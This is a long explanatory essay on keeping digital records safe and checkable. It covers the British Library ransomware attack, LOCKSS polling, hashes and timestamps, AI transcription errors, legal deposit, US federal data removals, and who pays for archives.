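Regular checks also lower the risk, because anyone who notices a missing copy can replace it from the others. With a yearly check, all three copies would have to disappear within the same year for the record to be lost. If the 5% risk is spread evenly over the ten years, the chance of losing all three this way is about 0.0001%, roughly a hundredth of the risk without checks. But checks can't lower *q*, because a shared event leaves no copy to restore from.

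### Two attacks

On the morning of 28 October 2023, a British Library employee could not get into the library's computer network. A criminal gang had copied about 600 gigabytes of files, encrypted many of the library's servers and destroyed others, according to the library's *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024). The library did not pay a ransom.

When a cyberattack hit the British Library in October 2023, it had secure copies of all its digital collections but no working servers to restore them to. Some of its old software would not run on the new, more secure servers, and other programs no longer had support from their makers. In March 2024, readers still could not use its online journals, theses or sound recordings, or the electronic works that publishers must supply to it by law. Readers at the partner libraries that share those electronic works could not use them either. About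 half of the physical collection was also unavailable, including everything in the automated vaults at the library's Yorkshire site. Email and payroll kept working because they ran on outside companies' servers.

The UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, explains in its *Statement on British Library's 2023 ransomware attack* (2025) that the attack escalated because an administrator account had no login check beyond a password. The library had protected the copies of its collections well, but the servers, the catalogue and the software that fetched books all depended on one network.

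A year later, attackers flooded the Internet Archive with requests, defaced its website and stole information about 31 million users, according to KQED's *Hackers Steal Information From 31 Million Internet Archive Users*. The Internet Archive (2024) took its site offline to improve security and said its stored data were safe. Many services took more than a week to return, according to The Record's *Internet Archive restores several services after website defacement, DDoS attack*. While the Wayback Machine was down, nobody could open the archived pages that Wikipedia links to in place of dead ones.

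Many references, including millions of Wikipedia's footnotes, now depend on the Wayback Machine, so if it failed, much of the web's past would become unavailable at once. When the American online magazine Salon announced its closure on 5 November 2026, after 31 years, the archive had more than 250,000 of its articles, according to *Salon's closure and its 250,000 articles in the Wayback Machine* (2026). Salon's own site was still up at the end of the month, but it was unclear how long it would stay up. If it closes, the Wayback Machine may have the only public copy of many of those articles.

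Smaller archives are not necessarily safer. WebCite, which saved web pages for scholars to cite, was offline from October 2021 to June 2023 and no longer accepts new pages.

### Libraries that check one another's copies

LOCKSS stands for "lots of copies keep stuff safe". Libraries used to protect printed journals without planning to, because hundreds of them bought the same journal. If one library burned down, the others could lend or copy theirs. When journals moved online, libraries began to rent access to the publisher's copy instead of keeping their own.

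*Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS* (Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2003) describes a system in which each library runs a cheap computer that collects the library's subscribed journals from the publishers' websites. If a publisher's copy becomes unavailable, readers get the library's copy at the original address. Cheap disks fail, so the computers regularly poll one another to compare their copies.

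According to CLOCKSS, an archive that runs on this software, one box picks other boxes at random and sends each a new random number. Each of them picks a random number of its own, computes a hash from the two numbers and each file, and returns the results. The first box does the same calculation on its own files and compares the results.

An unchanged file always has the same hash, so without the random numbers, a box that had lost its copy could keep sending a hash it had stored years earlier. Because each poll uses new random numbers, the box has to read the file again each time.

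If nearly all the votes match the first box's copy, nothing happens. If a large majority disagree with it, for example 80%, the box treats its copy as damaged and fetches a replacement from another box, according to *Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System*. It then checks the replacement against the votes. If the votes are split among several versions, the box repairs nothing and alerts its operators, according to LOCKSS's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

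Each LOCKSS box relies on the agreement of many boxes and trusts no single one. According to *2 P2P or Not 2 P2P?*, this mutual distrust is essential to prevent a chain of failures that could destroy every copy. A system that copied every file from one master would be simpler, but damage to the master would spread to all the copies.

The boxes also limit how fast anything can change, because old journals don't need urgent changes and a slow system gives people time to notice an attack. Maniatis and colleagues simulated an attacker who used a software flaw to take over a third of the boxes at once and kept attacking for decades. Beyond the effect of the takeover itself, the continued attack raised the chance that a reader would see a damaged copy by at most 3.5%.

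The simulation assumed that the boxes ran several independently written versions of the software, so that one flaw would not affect them all. CLOCKSS has 12 boxes at research libraries around the world, but they run the same program under central administration. A serious flaw or a mistaken command could reach all 12, so *q* is not zero, though it is lower than for one server.

Routine checking seems to work well. CLOCKSS polls each copy about every 100 days, so one of the 12 copies of any journal is checked about every eight days. In a sample of more than 40,000 completed polls, the overwhelming majority found that the copies agreed completely. Most of the exceptions probably came from machines that were still collecting their files.

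But polls can't show whether the publisher supplied the right text. If it sent all the boxes an article with a wrong figure, they would agree on the wrong figure. The method also suits journals better than news sites or town websites, where two boxes that visit a page on different days may collect different versions.

### How many scholarly articles have a safe copy

CLOCKSS keeps each publication closed until it is no longer available elsewhere, then opens it to everyone under a free licence. It has 65 million journal articles and 586,900 books, and has opened 82 titles, according to CLOCKSS's *Preserving Scholarship for Future Generations*. Portico, another preservation service for scholarly publications, had more than 147 million items at the end of 2024, including articles, books and newspaper issues. Software Heritage, which collects source code, had 28 billion files by March 2026 (Software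 Heritage, 2026).

Large collections can still leave many works out. Eve (2024), in *Digital Scholarly Journals Are Poorly Preserved*, took a random sample of 7,438,037 works with DOIs and looked for them in several archives. He found 58% of them in at least one archive and could not confirm any preserved copy of 28%. He excluded the other 14%, mostly because they were too recent, were not journal articles or lacked a usable date. Without the excluded works, the share with no confirmed copy is

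2,056,492 / (2,056,492 + 4,342,368) ≈ 32%.

Eve also counted how many archives had each work. He found 5.9 million copies of the 4.3 million preserved works, or about 1.4 each. If every preserved work has at least one copy, at most 36% can have two or more, so at least 64% were in only one archive. That archive may have many copies of its own, as CLOCKSS does, but those copies share an owner and a budget.

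Many small publishers make no arrangements to preserve their work. Eve, who worked at Crossref, the organisation that registers most scholarly DOIs, found that 33% of its members seemed to have no adequate preservation. Only about 1% had three-quarters of their works in three or more archives.

An article with no confirmed copy may still exist somewhere. Eve checked eight archives and did not count the repositories where universities store their researchers' papers, and publishers have their own files. But if a small publisher closes and nobody else has a copy, the article's DOI leads nowhere. Librarians can use the Keepers Registry, which collects reports from CLOCKSS and other archives, to see which archives hold a journal.

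### Copies that are not connected to anything

After the attack, the British Library planned backups that nobody can alter once they are written, and others disconnected from any network. An attacker who controls every server still can't reach the disconnected copies.

In 2003 the LOCKSS designers argued against offline backups because making them and fetching them for readers takes too much staff time, and because write-once discs were at least as unreliable as ordinary disks. In their own test network, the discs that held the software caused most of the errors. A disk in a cupboard can also fail unnoticed, while a damaged box on the network would lose a poll within months.

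The best arrangement probably combines polls, which protect against slow decay, with an offline copy, which protects against an attack that reaches the whole network. Someone still has to check the offline copy once in a while.

GitHub's Arctic vault holds the site's public software on reels of photographic film in a disused coal mine on Svalbard, a Norwegian archipelago. The film is meant to last for centuries, and it carries instructions that a person can read with a magnifying glass. But the vault contains nothing written since early 2020, and few people will ever check it. Offline copies of Wikipedia on memory cards are less durable, but thousands of people in different countries can have one.

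Even an intact file can become unreadable if no current program opens its format. Eve's post on the LSE blog (2024) gives this as a reason to treat preservation as ongoing work rather than a single deposit. CLOCKSS converts its files to newer formats as needed and keeps the originals, because conversion can lose or change something.

### When an archive alters its own captures

Archive.today, an anonymously run site many readers use to get around paywalls, became an example of a different danger in early 2026. In January, its pages began using visitors' browsers to flood a small blog with requests, after the blog's owner had written about who might run the site. Wikipedia's editors were already debating what to do when, on 18 February, they found evidence that the operator had altered archived pages. In some captures, an alias the operator used had been replaced with the blog owner's name.

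Two days later, English Wikipedia decided to stop using archive.today and remove its links to the site. Its articles cited the site almost 690,000 times. This account comes from Mitchsavl (2026), *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*, in The Signpost, the Wikipedia volunteers' newspaper.

The main objection to deprecating archive.today was that many sources survive only there. One commenter on the article complained that the discussion had closed about seven hours after the first report of tampering, and said they had heard of only one such case. Nobody has shown that the operator changed captures on other subjects. But a reader can't tell whether a given capture was altered, and nobody outside the site can inspect its files. If a second archive has the same page, the reader can compare the two. The loss is therefore mainly among pages that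 only archive.today captured, and those were already at risk. The site's creator admitted in 2021 that it was "doomed to die at any moment", according to Pixel Envy's *Wikipedia Deprecates Archive.today After Its Owner Seemingly Launched a Targeted DDoS Campaign*.

### What a hash and a timestamp can prove

A hash can reveal this kind of tampering. If one character in a file changes, for example from "4 of 60" to "9 of 60", the file's hash becomes completely different. With a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash. But an archive that stores the hash next to the file can replace both, so someone else has to keep a copy of the hash.

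Software Heritage identifies each file by a hash of its contents, so a reader with a copy from any source can check that it is the same file a programmer cited. In *No Knowledge Without Source*, Di Cosmo (2025) presents this identifier, now an international standard, as a way to make each piece of software both citable and verifiable.

A hash doesn't show when a file existed. The capture time in a WARC file doesn't prove it either, because the archive writes that line itself. For this, people use a timestamping service, which works like a notary. Suppose Tarn Hollow had used one on 12 April 2021:

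1. The town computes the hash of its results file and sends only the hash to the service.
2. The service adds the date and time, and signs the result with a secret key that only it has.
3. The town publishes the signed timestamp, or stores it with each copy of the file.
4. In 2026, the house buyer gets a copy of the file from any source, computes its hash and compares it with the one in the timestamp.
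5. The buyer checks the signature with the service's public key.

If both match, the file existed by 12 April 2021 and nobody has changed it since. The buyer doesn't need to trust the website that supplied the copy, so even a copy from archive.today is good enough.

The timestamp doesn't show that lead was in 4 of the 60 homes, that the town wrote the file, or that this was the only version. A dishonest official could have timestamped one file reporting 4 homes and another reporting 14, and later produced whichever was convenient. The timestamp also doesn't show whether a person or a program wrote the text, although a date before late 2022 makes a chatbot very unlikely.

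The signature can be trusted only if the service keeps its key secret, because anyone who steals the key can make timestamps with any date. The LOCKSS designers avoided secret keys because a key that has to stay secret for decades is likely to leak. One defence is to publish hashes where many people will keep them. The American company Surety began publishing hashes in the classified pages of the New York Times in 1995. To insert a false hash later, someone would have to replace every library's copy of that day's paper.

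One printed hash can cover a huge collection. The service pairs up the files' hashes, computes a new hash from each pair, and repeats this with the results until one hash is left. With about a million files (2²⁰), this takes 20 rounds. To prove that a file was in the collection, the owner needs just one neighbouring hash from each round, 20 in all.

Hash methods also become less secure over time. In 2017, researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI made two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older method. An archive has to timestamp its files again with a newer method before the old one fails.

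### Signed origin data

A timestamp doesn't show who made a file or how. C2PA, a standard from a group of technology and media companies including Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, attaches this information to the file. A camera or editing program writes a list of statements, such as which device was used, what changes were made, and whether an AI system generated the image. It adds a hash of the content and signs the whole list. If someone changes the image without updating the list, the hash no longer matches.

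The signature proves only that whoever had the key made those statements. A camera will correctly sign a photograph of a forged laboratory report, or of a screen showing an AI-generated picture. Keys and devices can also fail. In September 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for its signing service after a user got a camera to sign an image that it had not taken.

Many websites remove signed origin data when people upload a file, and most existing records never had any, so a missing signature is weak evidence that a record is false. Signed origin data will probably be most useful for new records from a known source, such as a laboratory that signs every report it issues.

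### Originals beside the AI's version

An archive can satisfy all these requirements and still fail readers if they can reach its records only through an AI system. Suppose the county library scans Tarn Hollow's laboratory report and has a model transcribe it. If the model misreads 1% of digits, and the 60 readings have three digits each, the chance that the transcription has at least one wrong digit is

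1 − 0.99¹⁸⁰ ≈ 84%.

Readers can work out most words despite a misread letter, but they can't correct a misread digit this way, because the wrong digit looks as plausible as the right one.

Copying errors of this sort can also happen without AI. In 2013, the German computer scientist David Kriesel found that some Xerox scanners were changing digits in documents, such as 6 to 8. Their compression software reused the image of one character for others that looked similar, so the altered pages looked clean. Anyone who had thrown away the paper could not have found the error.

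Language models can also add text. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found that about 1% of the transcripts OpenAI's Whisper program made from recorded speech contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Newer systems may do better, but checking their transcripts requires the recordings.

Three practices keep such a collection independent. The library keeps the untouched scan or recording, with its hash and date, and stores the transcription in a separate file that names the model and the day it ran. It links each passage of the transcription to its place in the original, so a reader who doubts a number can check it in seconds. Its catalogue lists each item's title, date, maker and location, and people can search it by ordinary words or browse it in order without a model.

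Readers need a catalogue because a chatbot that finds nothing may answer that nothing exists, as Perplexity did with the Georgian broadcaster's website. With an ordinary catalogue, a reader can see whether the county has any files on lead pipes. The library should also keep a copy of the catalogue elsewhere. The British Library's books were undamaged, but readers could not order many of them for months.

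As long as the originals are safe, AI is very useful for reading old records. Most archives have far more handwriting than anyone will ever transcribe. Even a rough transcription with several mistakes per page lets a historian search thousands of pages for a name and then read the few relevant ones. The errors do little harm, except that the search will miss some pages.

AI can also recover text from records that people can't read. The eruption of Vesuvius in the year 79 turned a library of papyrus scrolls at Herculaneum into lumps of carbon that break when anyone tries to unroll them. Researchers scanned some with X-rays, and in 2023 competitors in the Vesuvius Challenge trained models to detect traces of ink in the scans. The winners recovered more than 2,000 Greek letters from one scroll. Their models processed tiny patches and were not trained on the Greek language, so they couldn't fill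 a gap with a likely word. Papyrus scholars then read the resulting images themselves.

In *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks*, Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues (2022) tested how well Ithaca, an AI system trained on Greek inscriptions, could fill gaps in texts. They hid parts of known texts and asked for the missing letters. Historians working alone got 25% right, Ithaca alone got 62%, and historians who could see Ithaca's suggestions got 72%.

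Even at 72% accuracy, more than a quarter of the restorations were wrong. Long before AI, scholars who publish inscriptions began printing restored letters in square brackets, so that readers can see which letters are on the stone and which are guesses. An archive can mark a model's guesses the same way, as long as it also keeps a photograph of the stone.

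## Who should keep the records, and who should pay

Suppose it costs the county library $200 a year to keep Tarn Hollow's 60 readings safe. Perhaps 1,000 people would each value having them available at about 50 cents a year, since most will never look. The readings are worth $500 a year in total, so the library should keep them. But nobody would pay $200 alone, and people who paid nothing could read the file anyway.

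Economists call records like these a public good, because one person's use leaves just as much for the next person and it is hard to keep out people who haven't paid. *The Integrity of Public Access to Federal Data* (Marcum, 2026) describes open government data in these terms. Public goods that depend on individual buyers get less money than they are worth. The shortfall is especially large for records, because some of the people who will need them haven't been born yet.

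The same calculation can also show that a record isn't worth keeping. If each person valued the readings at 10 cents, their total value would be $100, and the library should spend its $200 on something else. Archivists have long discarded most records. Only 2% to 5% of US federal records go to the National Archives for permanent keeping, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Availability of Federal Data* (2026).

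But choosing what to keep also costs money. The Internet Archive has an annual budget of $30 million, according to Techstrong TV's *Knowledge and culture retained for all by the Internet Archive*. Even if all of it went on the Wayback Machine's 800 million captures a day, each capture would cost

$30 million / (800 million × 365) ≈ $0.0001.

If a librarian earning $30 an hour spent one minute deciding whether to save a web page, that minute would cost 50 cents, about 5,000 times the cost of saving the page. For ordinary web pages, saving everything the crawler reaches is cheaper than choosing. Choosing makes sense when one decision covers thousands of files, as the federal rules allow, or when saving something takes human work, as with a database behind a search form.

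The possible keepers differ in what they may copy, who pays them, who could make them delete a record, and who may read it.

| Keeper | What it may copy | Who pays | Who could make it delete | Who may read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National library | Much of the country's web, where the law provides for it | Taxpayers | Parliament, by changing the law | Mostly visitors to its reading rooms |
| Government agency | Its own records | Taxpayers | Its own leaders, within limits | Anyone, while the page is online |
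| Non-profit archive | What it can defend under copyright law | Donors, foundations, customers | Courts | Anyone online |
| Publisher | Its own work | Readers, advertisers, licensees | Its owner | Often only subscribers |
| University or volunteers | Federal works freely, other works less so | Universities, grants, unpaid time | Courts, and funders indirectly | Usually anyone online |
| AI company | Still in dispute | Customers and investors | Courts, or its own managers | Usually nobody outside |

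### National libraries and legal deposit

Legal deposit is the duty to give copies of published works to designated libraries. It has existed in English law since 1662, according to the British Library's *Electronic legal deposit material available* (2026), and the UK extended it to the web in 2013. The UK Government's *The Legal Deposit Libraries (Non-Print Works) Regulations 2013* (2013) let six libraries send crawlers to any site that has a UK web address or is produced or published in the UK, and the site must deliver its pages automatically. If a library gives a month's written notice, this also covers pages behind a login. A British newspaper that blocks the Internet Archive must therefore still supply its pages to the British Library.

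The rules leave out works that consist only of sound or film, and pages containing personal data that only a restricted group can see. The libraries' permission to make further copies for preservation doesn't cover works protected by database right, which applies to many of the collections that crawlers already struggle to save.

Reading is much more restricted than collecting. Readers have to visit one of the libraries, and each library may show a given page on only one screen at a time, so at most six people can read it at once. Nobody may read a page in its first seven days at the library. If access would unreasonably harm their interests, copyright owners can also ask the library to withhold a page for up to three years, and can renew the request. If Tarn Hollow were in Wales, the buyer could read the 2021 page at the National Library in Aberystwyth and pay for a printout of part of it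 for private study.

Libraries and publishers presented this as a compromise. A joint statement, JCLD's *Non-Print Legal Deposit regulations laid before parliament* (2013), describes the aim as a national archive that doesn't prejudice publishers' commercial interests. The compromise also addresses publishers' newer worry, since an AI company can't collect millions of articles from a screen in a reading room. But neither a Wikipedia footnote nor a chatbot can link readers to these copies.

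Other countries have made similar trades. France's national library, the BnF, keeps its web archive offline because of copyright law (BnF, *Web legal deposit instructions*). People can read it in the library's research rooms, and a 2014 decree authorised 26 other institutions to offer access (BnF, *Guide Archives internet*, 2025). Danish law lets the national library collect pages behind a paywall without paying (Royal Danish Library, *About collecting internet material*). But only researchers can apply to use the collection, because it contains sensitive personal information (Royal Danish Library, *Research access to netarkivet*).

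Norway sorts pages by who published them, according to the Norwegian Web Archive's *Researcher Access*. It treats the websites of public bodies as open data and is working on putting its copies of them online, while it can make publications with a responsible editor available at the National Library. This makes more sense than a single rule because a newspaper might lose sales if its articles were free to read in an archive, but a town loses nothing when people read its old water test results.

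Legal deposit doesn't protect a library from accidents. The UK Web Archive went offline after the cyberattack of October 2023, though its staff have kept collecting pages with crawlers on rented Amazon servers. Bingham (2026), in *The UK Web Archive*, hoped to restore it around the middle of 2026. The web archive was still unavailable in April, when the British Library reopened electronic journals and books to visitors.

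The United States has no comparable right to collect the web. The Library of Congress archives selected sites, generally notifying their owners and sometimes asking for permission. Even the older duty to deposit books weakened in 2023, when a federal appeals court ruled that the government couldn't demand free copies from Valancourt Books, a small publisher in Virginia, because this took its property without payment.

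### When the government is the keeper

Governments produce many of the records readers most need to check official facts, and they can also take them down. In January 2025, US federal agencies began removing or altering web pages and datasets after executive orders by President Trump. Much of the material concerned gender identity, diversity programmes, public health or the environment.

Counts of the lost data vary widely because they measure different things. Marcum found that 3,000 to 4,000 datasets had been removed from public access, according to the Data Rescue Project's *Understanding Federal Data Loss and Future Directions*. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do We Track Terminations of Federal Data?* counts 28 data products terminated by July 2026. That count covers collections and products that have ended for good, treats a survey with hundreds of files as one product,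 and leaves out anything an agency has put back. Agencies later restored most of the data they took down to comply with the first orders.

The Federation warns against relying on the total in Data.gov, the government's catalogue of datasets. Early in 2025 the total rose by 6,000 in one month and fell by 2,000 in the next. Such changes can happen when agencies reorganise their websites. The Congressional Research Service found that six federal organisations had dropped out of the catalogue's monthly reports by February 2026. Yet the total rose from roughly 305,000 datasets in January 2025 to about 364,000 in December.

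Most of the cuts were probably legal, according to the Data Rescue Project's summary of Marcum's findings. Federal law sets out how agencies add datasets to the catalogue but not whether or how they may remove them. An agency may also delete the copy of a file on its website if it keeps the official one. Citizens can request the official copy under the Freedom of Information Act, but only if they know about it. Agencies must seek public comment before changing a survey, but usually not before ending one.

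Courts made agencies restore some of the data, including the Social Vulnerability Index from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the index no longer receives updates.

Other groups had started copying before the removals. Harvard Law School's library had been mirroring the files linked from Data.gov since November 2024 and has more than 311,000 datasets, according to the Library Innovation Lab's *Libraries and Public Access to Federal Data* (2026). Inside Higher Ed reported that the Open Environmental Data Project, which remembered the removal of climate data in 2017, listed about 200 at-risk datasets. Three groups of data specialists set up the Data Rescue Project, and its first 500 or so volunteers saved over 1,200 reports, datasets and other resources, according to Ithaka S+R's *Preserving At-Risk Public Data*.

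US copyright law helped because it generally doesn't protect federal government works, so anyone may copy them. Storage was also cheap. Harvard's collection, at almost 18 terabytes, fits on one large hard drive. People's time was scarcer. By May 2026 the Data Rescue Project had more than 800 people, some working up to 40 hours a week, according to a Guardian article quoted by Price (2026) in *Things Were Going Dark Left and Right*.

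The End of Term Web Archive, a partnership that saves federal websites when a presidential term ends, began in 2008, when the National Archives announced that it wouldn't do this itself. Its latest crawl had collected over 100 million pages when it was two-thirds complete, according to *Update on the 2024/2025 End of Term Web Archive*. The partners planned to store an extra copy on Filecoin, a storage network spread over many computers.

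Copies taken every few years miss changes made in between. The Bureau of Prisons changed its report overnight when it stopped reporting inmates' gender identity. Nobody had archived the earlier version, so researchers can't tell how the bureau reclassified the data.

Outsiders also can't continue most government data collections. The nonprofit Climate Central revived a discontinued dataset of billion-dollar weather disasters by hiring the researcher who had run it. But no outsider can publish the misconduct records inside federal law-enforcement agencies, which used to go into a national database that the government has shut down.

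The Federation also considers how routine it is to end a given data collection, since every administration ends some. It doesn't object to the end of official GDP figures for metropolitan areas, because the agency explained its decision and still publishes the county figures. It does object to the end of a survey of mink farms because, although the industry is shrinking, COVID spread between animals and people on such farms.

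The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require agencies to archive their own websites every quarter or year and to keep each version of a dataset until its scheduled destruction date. Data.gov gives a current hash for each dataset but no earlier ones, so a reader can't tell whether today's file is the same as last year's. Publishing the old hashes would fix this cheaply, as long as somebody outside the government also kept a copy of them.

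### Non-profit archives and copyright

Most of the web is under copyright, and the Internet Archive relies on fair use, the rule in US law that allows some copying without permission. It lost its most important fair use case, which was about books. The archive scanned printed books it owned and lent out the scans, normally to one reader at a time for each printed copy. Four publishers sued in 2020, after the archive temporarily lifted that limit during the pandemic. In September 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the lending was not fair use, even with one reader per copy. The archive had already removed more than 500,000 books from lending, and it did not appeal to the Supreme Court.

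Nine months later, a federal judge in California ruled that it was fair use for the AI company Anthropic to buy and scan millions of printed books, throw away the paper, and train a model on the scans. But Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle the part of the case about its use of pirated books. Only the appeals court's ruling is binding on other courts. The two rulings differ because the archive gave its scans to readers, who might otherwise have bought or borrowed an e-book, while Anthropic kept its scans to itself. But together they make it legally safer to keep a copy that nobody can read than one that helps readers check facts.

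Losing a lawsuit could also bankrupt an archive. Record companies sued the Internet Archive in 2023 over 2,749 recordings that it had digitised from old discs. At the legal maximum of $150,000 each, the damages would have been about $412 million, or nearly 14 times its annual budget. The two sides settled in September 2025 without disclosing the terms.

Foundations pay for only a small part of the Internet Archive's work. Grantable's *Internet Archive*, based on US tax filings, lists $9.3 million in grants from 110 funders between 2020 and 2025. That is about $1.6 million a year, or 5% of the archive's budget, though the latest filings may be incomplete. Two funders, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the Mellon Foundation, gave 60% of the grant money. The archive also depends on individual donations and on fees from libraries that use its services.

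Branches abroad give an archive some protection from one country's courts and politics. After the 2016 US election, the Internet Archive announced that it would build a backup in another country, and the news spread widely because of Trump's coming presidency, according to LIMSWiki's *Internet Archive*. It now has sister organisations in Canada and Europe. A US judgment against the American organisation wouldn't automatically apply to them, but they share its software and much of its material, and their countries' copyright laws have no exception as broad as US fair use.

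In July 2025 Senator Alex Padilla of California named the Internet Archive a federal depository library, one of more than 1,000 that receive government publications for the public to read. This makes it easier for the archive to get federal documents but doesn't change its legal position on copyrighted pages.

Publishers and universities avoid some of these difficulties. Nobody disputes a newspaper's right to copy its own articles, but its owner may have little reason to keep them once the paper closes. A university has more reason to keep records, but it may depend on the government whose records it is saving. In April 2025 the Trump administration froze more than $2 billion in research grants to Harvard, which showed how much pressure a funder can put on an institution that keeps records. The dispute did not involve the law library's archive, and a judge later ruled the freeze illegal.

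### What AI companies pay for

AI companies have large private collections of web pages, but readers can't consult them. The companies are more likely to help by paying for records that other people keep.

Some AI companies already pay for access to Wikipedia's data. In January 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation announced that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity had become paying partners, alongside Google and others, according to The Decoder's *Some of the largest AI players are now paying Wikipedia for*. They get fast, reliable data feeds instead of collecting pages with crawlers, according to TechInformed's *Wikimedia Enterprise brings Amazon, Meta and Microsoft into paid Wikipedia data access*. *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity* notes that the financial terms were not disclosed. The companies are paying only for the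 service, and one that stopped paying could still download Wikipedia's free data dumps.

Khattar and Kostakis (2026) argue in *Mining the commons* that voluntary deals are not enough. They say small donors subsidise AI companies by paying for the servers that the companies' crawlers strain. They propose a "commons levy" on heavy commercial use by AI companies, with some of the money going to the smaller language editions, and a limit on the share of Wikimedia's budget that can come from any one company or industry. They do not give a figure for the levy or the limit.

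OpenSSL, a free program that protects much of the internet's traffic, is an example of how badly donations can work. It received about $2,000 a year in donations until a serious bug, Heartbleed, came to light in 2014. Emergency money then arrived, but it didn't last.

The counter-argument is that Wikipedia's volunteers chose a licence that allows commercial use, so AI companies owe nothing beyond the licence's terms, which include giving credit. This argument is stronger for the use of the text than for the use of the servers, because the licence doesn't entitle anyone to unlimited requests. A levy would also need a definition of an AI company that excludes universities and small free projects, and companies would probably pass some of the cost on to their customers.

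Publishers have made larger deals. In 2025 the New York Times licensed its articles to Amazon for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement would cover the Internet Archive's budget for 50 years. But this money goes to copyright owners, who don't have to spend any of it on archiving. A government could require any publisher that licenses its articles to AI companies to deposit a closed copy with a library. Britain already requires this deposit whether or not the publisher licenses its articles.

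Funders can also gain influence over the keeper. If one AI company gave the Internet Archive $10 million of its $30 million budget, the archive would find it hard to refuse the company's requests, such as hiding captures of its old privacy policies. With a limit of 5% per funder, the company could give at most $1.5 million, about as much as the archive gets from all its foundation grants in an average year, and the archive could survive without it. But the archive would then need at least 20 funders to cover its budget, and there are only a few leading AI companies. Five of them paying the maximum would cover a quarter of it.

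If the levy went into a public fund, no company could threaten a particular archive, but the government would decide who got the money. After the removals of 2025, this is not a small concern in the United States. A single large gift would give both companies and governments less control. An archive that spends 4% of its savings each year needs

$30 million / 0.04 = $750 million

to cover a $30 million budget indefinitely, about half the amount of the Anthropic settlement. Once it had the money, a funder could no longer threaten to withdraw it, although its managers could still spend it badly.

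### People who want a record to disappear

Some records harm people who never agreed to them. If Tarn Hollow published its 60 readings by address, a family whose tap had lead in 2021 might struggle to sell the house years after replacing the pipes. A buyer checking the chatbot's "4 of 60" needs the total and the laboratory's method, but not the family's address.

European law gives people a right to have organisations erase their personal data in some circumstances, often called the right to be forgotten. It makes an exception for archiving in the public interest where erasing the data would seriously damage that purpose. The right became widely known through a 2014 ruling by the EU's highest court. In 1998 a Spanish newspaper had printed notices about the forced sale of Mario Costeja González's property to pay his debts, and years later they still appeared in Google searches for his name.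 The court ruled that Google could have to remove such links from searches for his name, even though the newspaper's pages could stay online, where anyone who knew the page's address or the newspaper's date could still read them.

In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights accepted a Belgian order that made the newspaper Le Soir remove a driver's name from its online copy of an article about a fatal accident in 1994. The driver had long since served his sentence. His name remains in the printed newspaper, but the public online version no longer matches it.

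An archive can often protect people by delaying access instead of deleting records. The US government keeps individual census answers closed for 72 years and publishes the totals in the meantime. Tarn Hollow could do the same with its addresses. Some records, such as stolen medical files or images of abuse, are so harmful that deleting them is better.

Web archives can't easily sort pages this way, because crawlers save pages automatically, with no assessment of whom the pages might hurt. Denmark restricts its whole collection to researchers, which protects the people named in it but also keeps out anyone else who wants to check a harmless page. The Internet Archive shows its captures to everyone and deals with complaints afterwards, so the people named in the pages have to do the complaining.

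### One keeper or several

A national library with a legal right to copy websites can archive those that would refuse anyone else, and it can plan decades ahead. But it depends on one government for its rules and funding, and a single cyberattack closed the UK's web archive to readers for more than two years. The Congressional Research Service reports a similar worry about the United States' reliance on the Internet Archive.

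The American data rescues had many keepers, and no single order or attack could have reached them all. Without coordination, though, several groups can save the same famous datasets while nobody saves the obscure ones. Suppose five groups each have time to copy 200 of 1,000 datasets. If they choose at random, they save

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

of the datasets, and about 26% end up with two or more copies. If they all choose the same 200, they save only 20%. If they share out the list, they save everything, but each dataset has only one copy outside the government. The Data Rescue Project began as a shared spreadsheet for this reason, and it has since become a public tracker of who has saved what.

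Nobody has fairly compared the two arrangements, or measured what share of a country's important records each one saves and at what cost. Britain has collected web pages by legal right since 2013, while the Data Rescue Project started in 2025 and depends on people who may not be able to keep giving it 40 hours a week. The choice also depends on the record, because anyone with a hard drive can copy a federal dataset, but only a library with a legal right can reliably copy a newspaper that refuses archives.
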